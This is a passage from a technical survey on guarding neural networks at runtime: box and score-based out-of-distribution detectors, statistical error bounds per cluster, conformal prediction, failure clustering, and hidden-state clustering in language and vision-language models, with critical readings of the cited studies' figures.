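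Enlarging every box by a fixed factor has a similar effect and needs no extra data. On MNIST with five known and five unknown digits, a factor of 0.09 was enough to remove every false alarm. This figure comes from the test results, so new images might need a larger factor. The traffic-sign experiment, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, used boxes enlarged by 10% and a coarser clustering with τ = 0.3.

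Checking more layers makes the guard stricter, because every layer must accept the input. On MNIST, most of the extra rejections were justified. Checking only the last hidden layer was nearly sufficient when the network had been trained on many digit classes, but when it had been trained on few, combining layers caught more than any single layer did.

Henzinger and colleagues also tried other shapes. Balls were too coarse, since a ball has the same radius in every direction while neurons have different ranges. An octagon is a box with added limits on the sum and difference of each pair of neurons. In the two-neuron example, h₁ − h₂ is at most 0.04 for class A, so an octagon would exclude the corner of the box at (0.52, 0.45), where the difference is 0.07. On MNIST, boxes at four layers detected more than octagons at one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. Because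 both the shape and the number of layers changed, this suggests that adding layers is a faster way to gain precision, but not that boxes are the better shape for a given layer.

### Boxes for the network's mistakes

The guard in *Outside the Box* is built only from correct predictions. Wu and colleagues add a second set of boxes for each class, built from training inputs that the network wrongly assigned to that class. Their guard returns "accept" if an activation lies only in a box of correct predictions, "uncertain" if it lies in boxes of both kinds, and "reject" otherwise. The second set therefore adds no rejections and only changes some acceptances to "uncertain".

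In the worked example, the network assigns six training inputs to class 1, but two of them belong to class 2. The four correct ones form two clusters, one with low scores and one with high scores, and the two mistakes lie between them. The boxes do not overlap, so "uncertain" never occurs. Without clustering, a single box around the four correct inputs would contain the entire box around the mistakes. The original guard would then accept both mistakes, while the new one would mark them as uncertain.

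Many "uncertain" verdicts can mean that the boxes are too coarse or that the network mixes up the classes. To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues measure how much empty space clustering removes. They draw one large box around all n points, divide each side into n equal parts, and count the cells that the smaller boxes around the clusters touch. In a two-dimensional example with five points, the large box has 25 cells, and the boxes around two clusters touch 4 and 3 of them. The coverage, or fraction of cells touched, is 7/25 = 0.28, so clustering has removed 72% of the cells.

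Building 480 guards for one MNIST network, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve values of τ, took about 41 minutes. The unfamiliar inputs were images of clothing. At the output layer, the guards had few false alarms but many misses, and the number of correct acceptances usually changed only when τ was below about 0.1. For the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, τ made no difference to performance. One explanation is that their activations form round clouds, which the stopping rule seldom splits.

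A small τ can reduce misses, but Wu and colleagues warn that it can also produce clusters of one point, whose boxes accept only exact copies of known activations. The "uncertain" verdict then disappears without making the monitor more useful. They found no general rule for choosing the layer. The output layer worked best on MNIST, while the fourth from last was usually better on Fashion-MNIST. Clothing is also an easy kind of unfamiliar input for a network that classifies digits. Cheng and colleagues, who used the same two datasets, cite their own test as an example of unprincipled data collection.

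In *LoRA-BAM*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) report the figures that show the trade-off between false alarms and misses most clearly. They fine-tuned a small language model on medical questions, clustered activations from the layers that fine-tuning added, and enlarged each box by a multiple of the cluster's standard deviation. The guard should accept reworded medical questions and reject other subjects.

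| Enlargement, in standard deviations | Reworded medical questions rejected | Anatomy questions rejected | Law questions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64% | 84% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 45% | 70% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 39% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 9% | 22% | 55% |

No row in the table shows results good enough for practical use. How the network arranges its activations can matter more than how the boxes are drawn. Results improved when the fine-tuning also rewarded the model for giving a question and its rewording similar activations. With the boxes then set to accept about 95% of medical questions, the guard rejected 3% of reworded medical questions, 55% of anatomy questions and 95% of law questions. Each outside subject had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gain on anatomy is too large to be chance.

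### From a yes-or-no check to a score

A box guard treats an activation just outside its edge the same as one far away. This makes box guards hard to compare with others. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) collected 19 guards in one tool but had to leave the box guard out of its ranking, because the box guard has no single threshold to vary. The ranking used AUROC, the chance that a guard gives a random unfamiliar input a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one. A guard that guessed at random would have an AUROC of 50%.

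*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) adds the missing score. The simplest version counts how many neurons fall outside their intervals, and another adds up how far outside they fall. Each takes the lowest result among the boxes of the predicted class. In the two-neuron example, the activation (0.12, 0.36) falls outside one interval of the class B box by 0.08, so its count is 1 and its distance is 0.08. For class A, it falls outside both intervals, by 0.18 and 0.09, so its count is 2 and its distance is 0.27.

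A third version handles uncertain predictions by weighting the distance for each class by that class's predicted probability. If the network gives B 70% and A 30%, the weighted distance is 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.27, or about 0.14. This weighting hardly changed the results on CIFAR-10, but on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it raised AUROC from 91.8% to 95.1% for very different images.

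The method also draws its boxes in a larger set of features than it uses to cluster the data, whereas earlier guards used the same features for both. In an image network, each channel of a convolutional layer applies the same small filter at many positions. The method clusters by the share of positions at which each channel is on. This share changes little when an object moves sideways, so clustering by it avoids much of the trouble that shifted strokes cause when raw pixels are clustered. The boxes cover this share, each channel's lowest and highest values, and the activations of the layer before the output.

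For networks without convolutions, the method clusters on/off patterns. This could also help a solver, because fewer neurons can switch between on and off within a box.

The method uses complete-linkage clustering instead of k-means. It starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that would form a cluster with the smallest distance between its farthest points. This discourages long, thin clusters, so the boxes contain less empty space. For a class with n training images, it stops at about √n clusters.

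The evaluation used OpenOOD, a benchmark that applies different guards to the same trained networks. "Far" inputs, such as digits or textures shown to a network trained on everyday objects, differ strongly from the training data. "Near" inputs are other objects similar to those in the training data. The table gives AUROC for the best box score and for the best other method in the paper's comparison.

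| Training data | Far, boxes | Far, best other | Near, boxes | Near, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 93.5% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.7% | 82.9% | 80.3% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 95.1% | 94.0% | 84.1% | 84.8% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 95.1% | 96.5% | 78.6% | 81.4% |

Boxes are thus competitive, with a clear lead on far inputs for CIFAR-100. They also did best on near inputs for two transformer networks, at 82% and 83%, against 80% and 79% for the best alternatives. But an AUROC of 80% means that in one out of five pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image, the guard rates the familiar one as more unusual. The guard therefore gives weak protection against near inputs, which a network is most likely to confuse with familiar ones.

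The clustering algorithm mattered in some of these tests. Complete linkage gave the best results on far inputs, and k-means did worse. More clusters improved complete linkage on CIFAR-10 but slightly hurt it on near inputs for CIFAR-100, probably because a box around a few images has unreliable edges. Changing the features used for clustering moved AUROC by less than 1.5 points. The choice of layers had a larger effect. Adding four convolutional layers to the layer before the output raised the score on far inputs for CIFAR-10 from 92.5% to 95.5%, but lowered the score on near inputs for CIFAR-100 from 79.6% to 76.2%.

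A good average on one benchmark may not carry over to another kind of unfamiliar input. Azeem and colleagues tested guards on an MNIST network, and the one that best detected random noise, with an AUROC of 89%, scored 0% on images with inverted colours because it rated every inverted image as more normal than the real digits.

### Predicting mistakes on familiar inputs

Networks also make mistakes on inputs that resemble their training data, and a guard against unfamiliar inputs is not designed to catch those mistakes. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024), Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of SelfChecker and DeepInfer, two tools that predict whether a given output is wrong. They then compared both with Prophecy, which nobody had used for this purpose before. None of the three tools uses boxes, but they are also used to decide which outputs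 to trust.

SelfChecker estimates the density of each class's training activations at every layer, and raises an alarm when most of the selected layers indicate a different class from the one predicted. DeepInfer works backwards from a condition on the output to conditions on the input. Prophecy, whose rules for handwritten digits appear in the previous section, here learns separate rules for correct and incorrect outputs and combines the layers' results by voting.

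Pinconschi and colleagues reproduced SelfChecker's results on the only network available for it, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 80% accuracy. SelfChecker caught 1,251 of the network's 1,955 mistakes (64%) and raised false alarms on 239 of its 8,045 correct predictions (3%). Their results for DeepInfer matched the published ones on two of its four datasets. They had to change the code to run SelfChecker on tabular data and DeepInfer on images. Prophecy already ran on both.

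They conclude that DeepInfer performs best on average, but their tables appear to contain a counting error. For all 30 networks, the "true" positives and negatives listed for DeepInfer and Prophecy add up to the number of inputs that the network classified correctly, when they should add up to the number that the tool judged correctly. If "positive" means an alarm, as DeepInfer's alarm rates elsewhere in the paper suggest, the re-sorted counts show that DeepInfer catches 76% of mistakes on CIFAR-10 but raises false alarms on 49% of correct predictions. On the first of the bank-customer networks, the figures are 75% and 70%, barely better than chance. SelfChecker's results on the bank data have a different problem, since they imply 538 mistakes even for a network that made 189.

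Prophecy's counts, sorted the same way, show that it caught only 10% of the mistakes on CIFAR-10, with false alarms on 1% of correct predictions. The network had made few mistakes on its training data, so the decision trees had few examples of mistakes to learn from. With a balanced set of correct and incorrect examples, Prophecy caught 73% of the mistakes, with false alarms on 19% of correct predictions. Boxes for misclassified inputs also have few examples to draw on when the network is accurate.

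SelfChecker's result on CIFAR-10 does not have this counting problem, but a false-alarm rate of 3% could still mean that most alarms are false on a more accurate network. On this network, 84% of the alarms were justified because one prediction in five was wrong. If a network were 99% accurate and the tool's rates stayed the same, 10,000 inputs would produce about 64 justified alarms and nearly 300 false ones. The check was also slow, at about 0.14 seconds per image on a server.

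## Measured error rates for each cluster

A solver often cannot determine whether a box or ball is a verified region, especially for a large network. One can still measure the network's error rate there by collecting fresh inputs that fall in the region, labelling them and counting the mistakes. The count gives an upper bound on the error rate, at a stated confidence, for inputs from the same source as the sample.

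Such a bound is weaker than a proof because an error rate of up to 1% leaves mistakes that an attacker could find. But it is stronger in one respect, because each fresh input has its own label and the bound therefore applies to correctness without relying on the same-label hypothesis.

### How many samples a bound takes

If the true error rate in a cluster is p, the network gets n independent samples all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300 this is 4.9%, so 300 correct answers with no errors give an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate, with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes with no errors, the bound is about 3/n.

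If the sample contains k errors, the usual choice of upper bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the error rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing k or fewer errors. For a sample of 300, the bound is 1.6% with one error and 3.5% with five.

A 95% confidence level means that, over many repetitions, at most one bound in twenty would be too low. With 100 clusters, five bounds could be too low on average, and nobody would know which. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the clusters, so that each bound has at most a 0.05% chance of being too low and all 100 hold together with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.0005 gives a bound of p ≈ 2.5% for each cluster.

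| Fresh samples per cluster, all correct | Bound for one cluster | Each of 100 clusters | Each of 7,100 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 44% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 22% | 33% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.25% | 0.39% |

The number of clusters has a modest effect on each error bound, but the total amount of data needed grows quickly with it. DeepSafe found 7,100 clusters for ACAS Xu, so testing 300 fresh labelled inputs in each would take 2.13 million inputs. Its MNIST clusters had about 13 images on average. Testing a cluster that small on another 13 images would reveal very little about its error rate, even if the network classified them all correctly.

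### Why the bound needs fresh data

Suppose there are 1,000 clusters, each with 30 test inputs, and the network's true error rate is 5% in all of them. By luck, about 215 clusters will show no errors. Pooling the 6,450 test inputs from only those clusters would give an upper bound on the error rate of about 0.05%, a hundred times lower than the true rate. New inputs from the same clusters would show an error rate of about 5%.

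Forming clusters on the same data used to measure their error rates causes the same problem. If an algorithm keeps splitting until each group contains only correct answers or only mistakes, some groups will have no measured errors however bad the network is. The network labelled the points in DeepSafe's ACAS Xu clusters, so their error rate is zero by construction. The regions have to be fixed before anyone looks at the data used to calculate the bound.

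*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is easy to get wrong in a more elaborate procedure. Its language models answer a multiple-choice question only if an uncertainty score is below a threshold. The user groups the questions, for instance by subject and difficulty, rather than clustering them. Each group gets the loosest threshold at which the Clopper–Pearson bound, with a Bonferroni correction, stays within an error limit. Questions go to their narrowest group first, and any left over go to broader groups.

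The narrow groups' thresholds determine which questions are left over. If the leftover questions come from the same data used to set those thresholds, they are no longer a random sample. Salem and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee for a version that uses separate data at each level. Their default version reuses the data, which loosens the guarantee by less than 1% on average, but by 34% in the worst case on a small dataset.

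Even the version with separate data seems flawed, because it tests up to 100 thresholds on the same examples and keeps the loosest one that passes, without correcting for the number of tests. Testing from the strictest threshold to the loosest and stopping at the first failure would avoid this problem.

On a benchmark of science questions, a single threshold for all questions exceeded the error budget in about 11% of trials, and in up to 47% when the mix of groups shifted. With a separate threshold for each group, two of the three models never exceeded the budget in 500 trials, though they answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions. Salem and colleagues point out that zero in 500 is compatible with a true rate of exceeding the budget of about 0.6%. The trials resample one dataset, so the 0.6% does not apply to new questions.

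### Adding up the clusters

If operation visits cluster i with probability wᵢ and the error rate there is λᵢ, the overall error rate is

λ = Σ wᵢ λᵢ.

Replacing each λᵢ with its upper bound gives an upper bound on λ. The calculation also needs a term for inputs outside every cluster. If there is no fallback and no test data for these inputs, the cautious assumption is that their error rate is 100%. This hypothetical example applies the same bounds to two patterns of use.

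| Region | Bound on error rate | Share of first use | Adds | Share of second use | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 0.5% | 70% | 0.35% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Cluster B | 1% | 25% | 0.25% | 25% | 0.25% |
| Cluster C | 10% | 4% | 0.40% | 30% | 3.00% |
| Outside | 100% | 1% | 1.00% | 5% | 5.00% |
| Overall | | | 2.00% | | 8.45% |

In the first pattern, the 1% of inputs outside the clusters account for half the total. Calculating the second total requires new shares but no further tests of the network. This works as long as the mix of inputs within each cluster stays the same. If the new inputs in cluster A all came from its edge, its 0.5% error rate would no longer apply. The shares are also estimates, so a careful calculation would allow for their uncertainty.

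If the pattern of use is already known, adding up cluster bounds gives a much looser bound on the overall error rate than pooling the data. With 100 equally used clusters and 300 correct answers out of 300 in each, the sum is 2.5%, while the pooled sample of 30,000 gives a bound of 0.01%. The separate bounds are still worth computing when someone needs to know where the network is weak, or when the pattern of use may change.

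*Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) gives each k-means cluster a probability but passes only its centroid through the network. This shows roughly where the outputs go, but the probabilities don't bound how far the outputs for other points in a cluster may differ from the centroid's output.

### Fixed cells and the operational profile

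In engineering, the operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds a reliability model on the weighted sum above, and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends it to images and robots. The regions are small fixed cells rather than clusters.

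In the main example, the inputs are points in a unit square. Dong and colleagues divide the square into 62,500 cells. They base the cell size on the smallest distance between examples with different labels, so that each cell should have only one true label. They estimate each cell's weight by smoothing the data, and its error rate by running the network on random points in the cell.

A cell that contains examples with different labels counts as always wrong, which is cautious. A cell with no examples gets the label that the network predicts most often there. This can hide errors, because a network that is wrong throughout an empty cell still gets a perfect score for it.

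The plain average of the cell error rates was 0.30%. The weighted average was higher, at 0.49%, because the boundary between the labels runs through a part of the square where inputs are common. The error rate on the test set was 1.8%. Dong and colleagues assume that their data are representative of operation. If this is true of the test set, the 1.8% is a direct estimate of the same quantity as the weighted average, and the model seems to underestimate the error rate. This may be partly due to how it labels empty cells.

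The published upper bound, 0.4899%, is also suspiciously close to the estimate of 0.4891%. The formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, but the published bound matches adding 1.96 times the listed variance itself. If the variance column really lists variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

Images have far too many possible cells to check, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers (8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10), estimate the weights in the compressed space, and measure error rates in randomly selected balls around known images. Clusters could replace the cells or balls without changing the weighted sum. Each region would then have more data, but a wide cluster is less likely than a tiny cell to have a single true label, so each test input would need its own label.

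The same sum can include error bounds from proofs. If a solver has proved that the network gives the right label over 90% of a cell's volume, and inputs are spread evenly in the cell, the network's error rate there is at most 10%.

### Finding safe boxes by sampling

ε-ProVe, the method that Marzari and colleagues propose for listing safe regions, uses sampling to find the regions as well as to test them. It needs no clusters or labelled data, only a property that the output should have.

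1. Draw 3,500 random points from a box, starting with the whole input domain of interest.
2. If every output has the property, record the box as safe. If none does, record it as unsafe.
3. Otherwise, split the box in two and repeat with each part, down to a minimum size.

The guarantee uses the same arithmetic as the run of 300 correct answers. If more than 0.5% of a box violates the property, the chance that none of the 3,500 points lands on a violation is below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 40 million. Even for 10,000 boxes, the chance that any of them passes wrongly is well under 0.1%. Marzari and colleagues call this result a statistical tolerance limit, after work by Wilks in 1942. It holds for any network.

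Their theorem corrects for the number of boxes the method returns, but it should count every box tested, including those the method later split. With their limit of 18 successive splits, a run could in principle test about 524,000 boxes, though actual runs probably test far fewer. Testing all 524,000 would raise the chance of a wrong pass to at most 1.3%.

The guarantee's two percentages are easy to misread. The 99.9% confidence refers to the random draw of sample points, not the chance that an aircraft will be safe. The 99.5% is a share of each box's volume, which may differ from the share of inputs met in operation. In five dimensions, a smaller box can span 35% of each input's range and still fill only 0.5% of the volume. If real encounters are concentrated in that smaller box, most of them could violate the property even though the larger box is labelled safe by ε-ProVe.

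ε-ProVe is fast and finds most of the safe volume. On one ACAS Xu network, it took 27 seconds to find 2,462 boxes that cover 97.5% of the domain for a standard property. A million random samples gave an estimate of 99.3% safe, but sampling does not locate the safe inputs. On a small network with two inputs, ε-ProVe found 78.5% of the domain safe in 0.4 seconds, while an exact method found 79.1% in almost four hours. ε-ProVe did slightly worse on a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, where it found 64.7% of the domain safe, against an estimate of 67.6%.

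Marzari and colleagues also checked all 252 boxes for another small network with an exact counting tool. Only two contained any violations, at 0.03% and 0.05% of their volume, about a tenth of what the guarantee allows. It is unsurprising that 3,500 points missed violations this small, since the chance of missing 0.05% is still 18%. Where a proof matters, a sensible next step would be to run a solver on the boxes, since the property is likely to hold there.

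### Sets of labels with a guarantee for each cluster

Conformal prediction lets the user choose an acceptable error rate, then outputs a set of labels, rather than a single label, to meet it. For a 10% error rate, the set contains the right label with 90% probability. Researchers call this probability "coverage", but the word can also mean the share of inputs that fall inside guaranteed regions.

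If a cluster has 99 fresh labelled examples, each one gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gives to its true label, and the 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the output for a new input is every label with a probability of at least 30%. An image that the network rates 55% cat, 35% dog and 10% fox gets the set {cat, dog}. The method works because the new input's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when it is added to the old scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

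*Self-Organized Conformal Prediction* (Berthier, Shokry and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction separately to each group found by an unsupervised algorithm. The algorithm is a self-organising map, which places centroids on a grid so that neighbours on the grid tend to be similar. Because the map is fitted to the training inputs before the calibration data is used, the 90% guarantee holds exactly for each group. A group with fewer than nine calibration examples gets an infinite threshold, so its output is every label, which always includes the correct one but gives no information about which it is.

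To avoid this, the method can borrow examples from neighbouring groups, but the guarantee for the central group then weakens by as much as the groups' scores differ. On ten datasets, the method reduced the average gap between actual and intended coverage across separate k-means clusters by 14.8%, while the outputs grew by 3%. This is a modest improvement, since a gap of 5 percentage points would shrink to about 4.3. In the broader comparison, which used borrowing and different scores, the gap shrank in 43 of 50 cases.

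The exact guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With nine examples in a group, there is a 13% chance that the threshold gives less than 80% coverage for that group. With 99 examples, coverage typically stays within about 3 percentage points of 90%. Anyone who needs confidence about a particular cluster can compute a Clopper–Pearson bound from fresh data or use a larger calibration set.

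Some methods that use clustering do not give a guarantee for each cluster. *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2026) clusters a network's internal representations and uses the mix of labels in nearby clusters to improve the probabilities. It guarantees overall coverage but explicitly does not claim an exact result for each cluster. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) groups classes instead of inputs, and its guarantee holds for a group of classes but not for every class in it.

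The coverage guarantee holds even if the clusters are poor. *SpeedCP* (2025) proves this for cluster assignments from an estimated representation, though a poor estimate may make the output sets larger.

### Clustering the failures

Another approach is to cluster the inputs that a network gets wrong. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, which does this to help engineers find the causes of failures. The team developed HUDD with a maker of car sensors.

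For each misclassified test image, HUDD works backwards from the output to calculate how much each neuron contributed to it, producing a heatmap for each layer. It then groups images with similar heatmaps by repeatedly merging the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance. HUDD uses the layer with the most compact clusters. An engineer looks at about five images per cluster and tries to name what they have in common. HUDD then picks new images that resemble the clusters, and engineers label them and add them to the training data.

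In a network that tracks a driver's gaze, some clusters contained images of eyes with the pupil barely visible, and others contained gaze angles close to the border between two labels. Another cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead. The network had no label for that direction, so retraining with the existing labels could not have fixed the problem.

Fahmy and colleagues tested six networks, with between 506 and 5,371 failures each. HUDD produced 14 to 20 clusters for five of them and 71 for the sixth, so engineers would need to look at only 1.5% to 23% of the failures. For three networks with simulated images, Fahmy and colleagues could use the simulator's settings to check whether each cluster matched a plausible cause. By criteria chosen in advance, 36 of the 46 clusters did. They found explanations for the other ten, such as visible teeth, by looking at the images. This is weaker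 evidence, because people can find something in common in almost any small group of pictures.

Retraining raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but most of this came from having more data. For the network with the largest gain, accuracy rose from 45% to 75% with HUDD and to 74% with the better of two simpler ways of choosing images. Across the six networks, accuracy was 0.3 to 2.1 points higher with HUDD than with the better alternative.

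A stronger test is to create failures with known causes and see whether clustering recovers them. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, tested 99 combinations of methods this way, with causes such as poor lighting and a badly set camera. The best combination described each image with features from a separate, pre-trained network rather than the failing one, compressed them, and grouped them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that treats dense areas as clusters. In the best pipelines, an average of 94.3% of the images in a cluster had the same cause, and the clusters captured 96.7% of the causes. These pipelines also worked for causes behind fewer than 10% of the failures.

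Those percentages cover only failure causes present in the test images. A condition missing from the test set cannot form a cluster. Suppose the network always fails in a situation that occurs in one in 10,000 inputs. A random test set of 2,825 images, the size used for two of the networks in the HUDD study, has a 75% chance of containing no example of it. Simulated test sets can have similar gaps. Fahmy and colleagues note that the simulator for the gaze network produces very few images of a head turned fully to one side, where one eye is hardly visible.

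If engineers name a cause of failure in advance, they can estimate an upper limit on how often it occurs even when they observe no failures from it. If none of 2,825 random images shows a failure from that cause, such failures make up at most about 0.1% of inputs, at 95% confidence. A system that processes a million images a day could still have hundreds of these failures daily.

A cluster of failures does not give an error rate, because it leaves out the successes. Fifty failures in dim light might come from 60 dimly lit images or from 6,000. To find the rate, researchers have to define the region so that it includes correct answers too, collect fresh inputs from it, and count the successes and failures.

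## Clusters of hidden states in large language and vision-language models

Measuring the error rate in a region requires deciding which inputs fall in it and whether each output is right. Both decisions are harder with large language models. Their input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) of any length, so two inputs may have different numbers of coordinates. Each layer produces a vector of activations, called a hidden state, for every token. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a mid-sized open model, a hidden state has 3,584 values and there are 28 layers, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces about 100 million activations. Anyone clustering them must first choose a few tokens and layers.

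The output has no single right label either, because many answers can be acceptable. Researchers therefore use a yes-or-no property, such as whether the final number is right or whether the text is harmful, and a program, a person or another model judges it. The studies in this section measure how often outputs have the property when the hidden state lies in a region. None of them attempts a proof. Most of their models have 1 to 9 billion parameters, while the largest network in the 2026 solver competition had 138 million.

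### CLUE's two centroids

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, use the change in hidden states over this reasoning trace to judge whether the answer is right:

1. Record the hidden states of every layer at the marker that opens the reasoning and at the marker that closes it. Subtract the opening values from the closing ones, which removes much of what is specific to the prompt.
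2. Do this for 10,000 traces that ended in a correct answer and 10,000 that did not. These are the model's own attempts at problems from two collections of competition mathematics, AIME and MATH, and a program checks the answers.
3. Average the changes over the successful traces to get one centroid, and over the failed traces to get another.
4. For a new trace, measure the Euclidean distance to each centroid layer by layer, and average over the layers. Accept the trace if the success centroid is nearer.

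Suppose a model has two layers with two values each. The success centroid is (1, 0) in the first layer and (4, 0) in the second, and the failure centroid is (0, 0) in the first and (0, 2) in the second. A new trace has hidden-state changes of (0, 0) and (4, 2). Its distances from the success centroid are 1 and 2, which average 1.5. Its distances from the failure centroid are 0 and 4, which average 2, so CLUE accepts the trace. The trace is closer to the failure centroid by 1 in the first layer, but this is outweighed by the second layer, where it is closer to the success centroid by 2.

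CLUE uses labels to form its two groups, not a clustering algorithm, despite the "clustering" in its full name. Its regions are also unbounded, so it accepts or rejects even a trace unlike anything in the data, whereas a ball or a box would exclude such a trace.

When Liang and colleagues plotted the changes in two dimensions, the groups overlapped in the early layers, began to separate in the middle layers and formed distinct clusters in the last layers. The distance between the centroids also grew with depth, usually peaking near the end. That growth is weaker evidence than the plots, because the distance would also grow if activations got larger in later layers. Dividing the distance by the spread within each group would have ruled out this explanation.

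### How well CLUE judges answers

The main tests used 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and the 30 in AIME 2025. Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model and test | Share of traces correct | CLUE's accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner verdict | Share correct among accepted traces |
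|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, 2024 | 45.0% | 80.9% | 55.0% | 83% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, 2025 | 35.0% | 85.2% | 65.0% | 77% |
| Polaris-4B, 2024 | 79.2% | 81.1% | 79.2% | 87% |
| Polaris-4B, 2025 | 75.4% | 77.7% | 75.4% | 89% |

The first row shows that when a Nemotron trace on these problems is nearer the success centroid, its answer is right about 83% of the time, a large improvement on 45%. For Polaris, CLUE is only about two points more accurate than accepting everything. Given just the final answers, GPT-4o judged 59% of Nemotron's correctly in both years, and 80% and 73% of Polaris's, respectively. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so it is easy to beat.

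These figures may partly reflect the difficulty of the problems. A rule that only recognised hard problems would also look accurate, even if it could not tell a correct attempt from an incorrect one at the same problem. Of all possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace, at most one in 30 comes from the same problem. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) reconstructed a published method that predicts success from the first few tokens of reasoning. Using four tokens, it had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems but 0.496 within a problem, which is no better than chance. CLUE has much more information because it uses the end of the reasoning, but its accuracy figures do not separate the effect of problem difficulty from the ability to tell correct attempts from incorrect ones.

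A second experiment does compare attempts at the same problem. Liang and colleagues ranked the 64 attempts by distance to the success centroid and took a majority vote among the nearest 16. For Nemotron on AIME 2024, this solved 21 of 30 problems (70.0%), compared with 17 (56.7%) for a vote among all 64. Over three models and both years, the method solved nine more of 180 problems. This suggests that the hidden states carry some information about the attempt itself, but the experiment did not compare them with trace length. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that long solutions go wrong more often. It also finds that hidden states early in the reasoning add little across questions once difficulty is taken into account, but can still separate two answers to the same question.

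The centroids built from mathematics transfer only weakly to GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Voting among the nearest 16 traces raised accuracy by 0, 3.0 and 1.5 percentage points for the three models. Taking only the nearest trace gave 52.5% for Polaris, below the 55.2% from picking a trace at random.

For WebInstruct, which covers subjects from physics to law, Liang and colleagues built new centroids from its own training questions. Accuracy was still only about 60% for both models. If the counts listed with the results are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, rejecting every Nemotron solution would have been 68% accurate.

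A model can also judge another model's traces by reading them and measuring its own hidden states. Nemotron raised DeepSeek-7B's AIME 2024 score from 76.7% to 80.0% this way. Liang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning separates successes from failures better than training by imitation does, because it gives feedback on both. This is plausible, but the gain for DeepSeek-7B is one problem, and the comparison covers only four models, which also differ in other ways.

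### Prophecy's rules for CLIP

CLIP is a vision-language model that scores how well a caption fits an image, so it can classify a picture by choosing between captions. It correctly labelled 98.1% of 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks. Gopinath and colleagues recorded one layer's activations for the 97 images CLIP mislabelled and 400 it labelled correctly. The layer has 1,024 values at each of 257 positions, or 263,168 in all. Prophecy then used a decision tree to learn threshold rules from these activations, as it had for handwritten digits.

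| | Rule for correct classifications | Rule for mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 6 | 3 |
| Training images that follow it | 277 | 21 |
| Training precision | 100% | 100% |
| Test images that follow it | 103 | 11 |
| Test precision | 67.0% | 36.4% |
| Precision of picking test images at random | 67.1% | 32.9% |

The last row comes from the published recall figures, which imply that the test set had 100 correct cases and 49 mistakes. The rule for correct classifications matched 69 of the correct cases and 34 of the mistakes, about 69% of each, so it gives no information about whether CLIP is right. The rule for mistakes matched four of the 49 mistakes, and its small advantage over picking cases at random could easily be luck. Gopinath and colleagues nonetheless see potential in the rules.

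Perfect training precision means little here, because Prophecy keeps only the rules that have it, and such rules are easy to find with so many activations and so few images. If the activations were pure noise, each neuron would put the 348 training images in random order, and the chance that the five images at a given end were all mistakes would be about 1 in 24,000. With 263,168 neurons and two ends each, there would still be about 22 such cases on average. In each, a single threshold would separate at least five of the 48 mistakes from all 300 correct images, and the tree can add more thresholds until every leaf is pure.

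A second attempt, with separate rules for cars and trucks, had the same problem. The rule for correctly classified cars had a test precision of 59%, which is lower than the 64% obtained by accepting all of CLIP's car labels.

These rules support conclusions only about the training images. More mistakes would help, but at CLIP's error rate, collecting a thousand would require over 50,000 images. Reducing the number of activations first, for instance by averaging over positions, would take less work. CLUE is less prone to the problem because it averages 20,000 traces instead of searching for the thresholds that fit best.

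### Regions on new tasks

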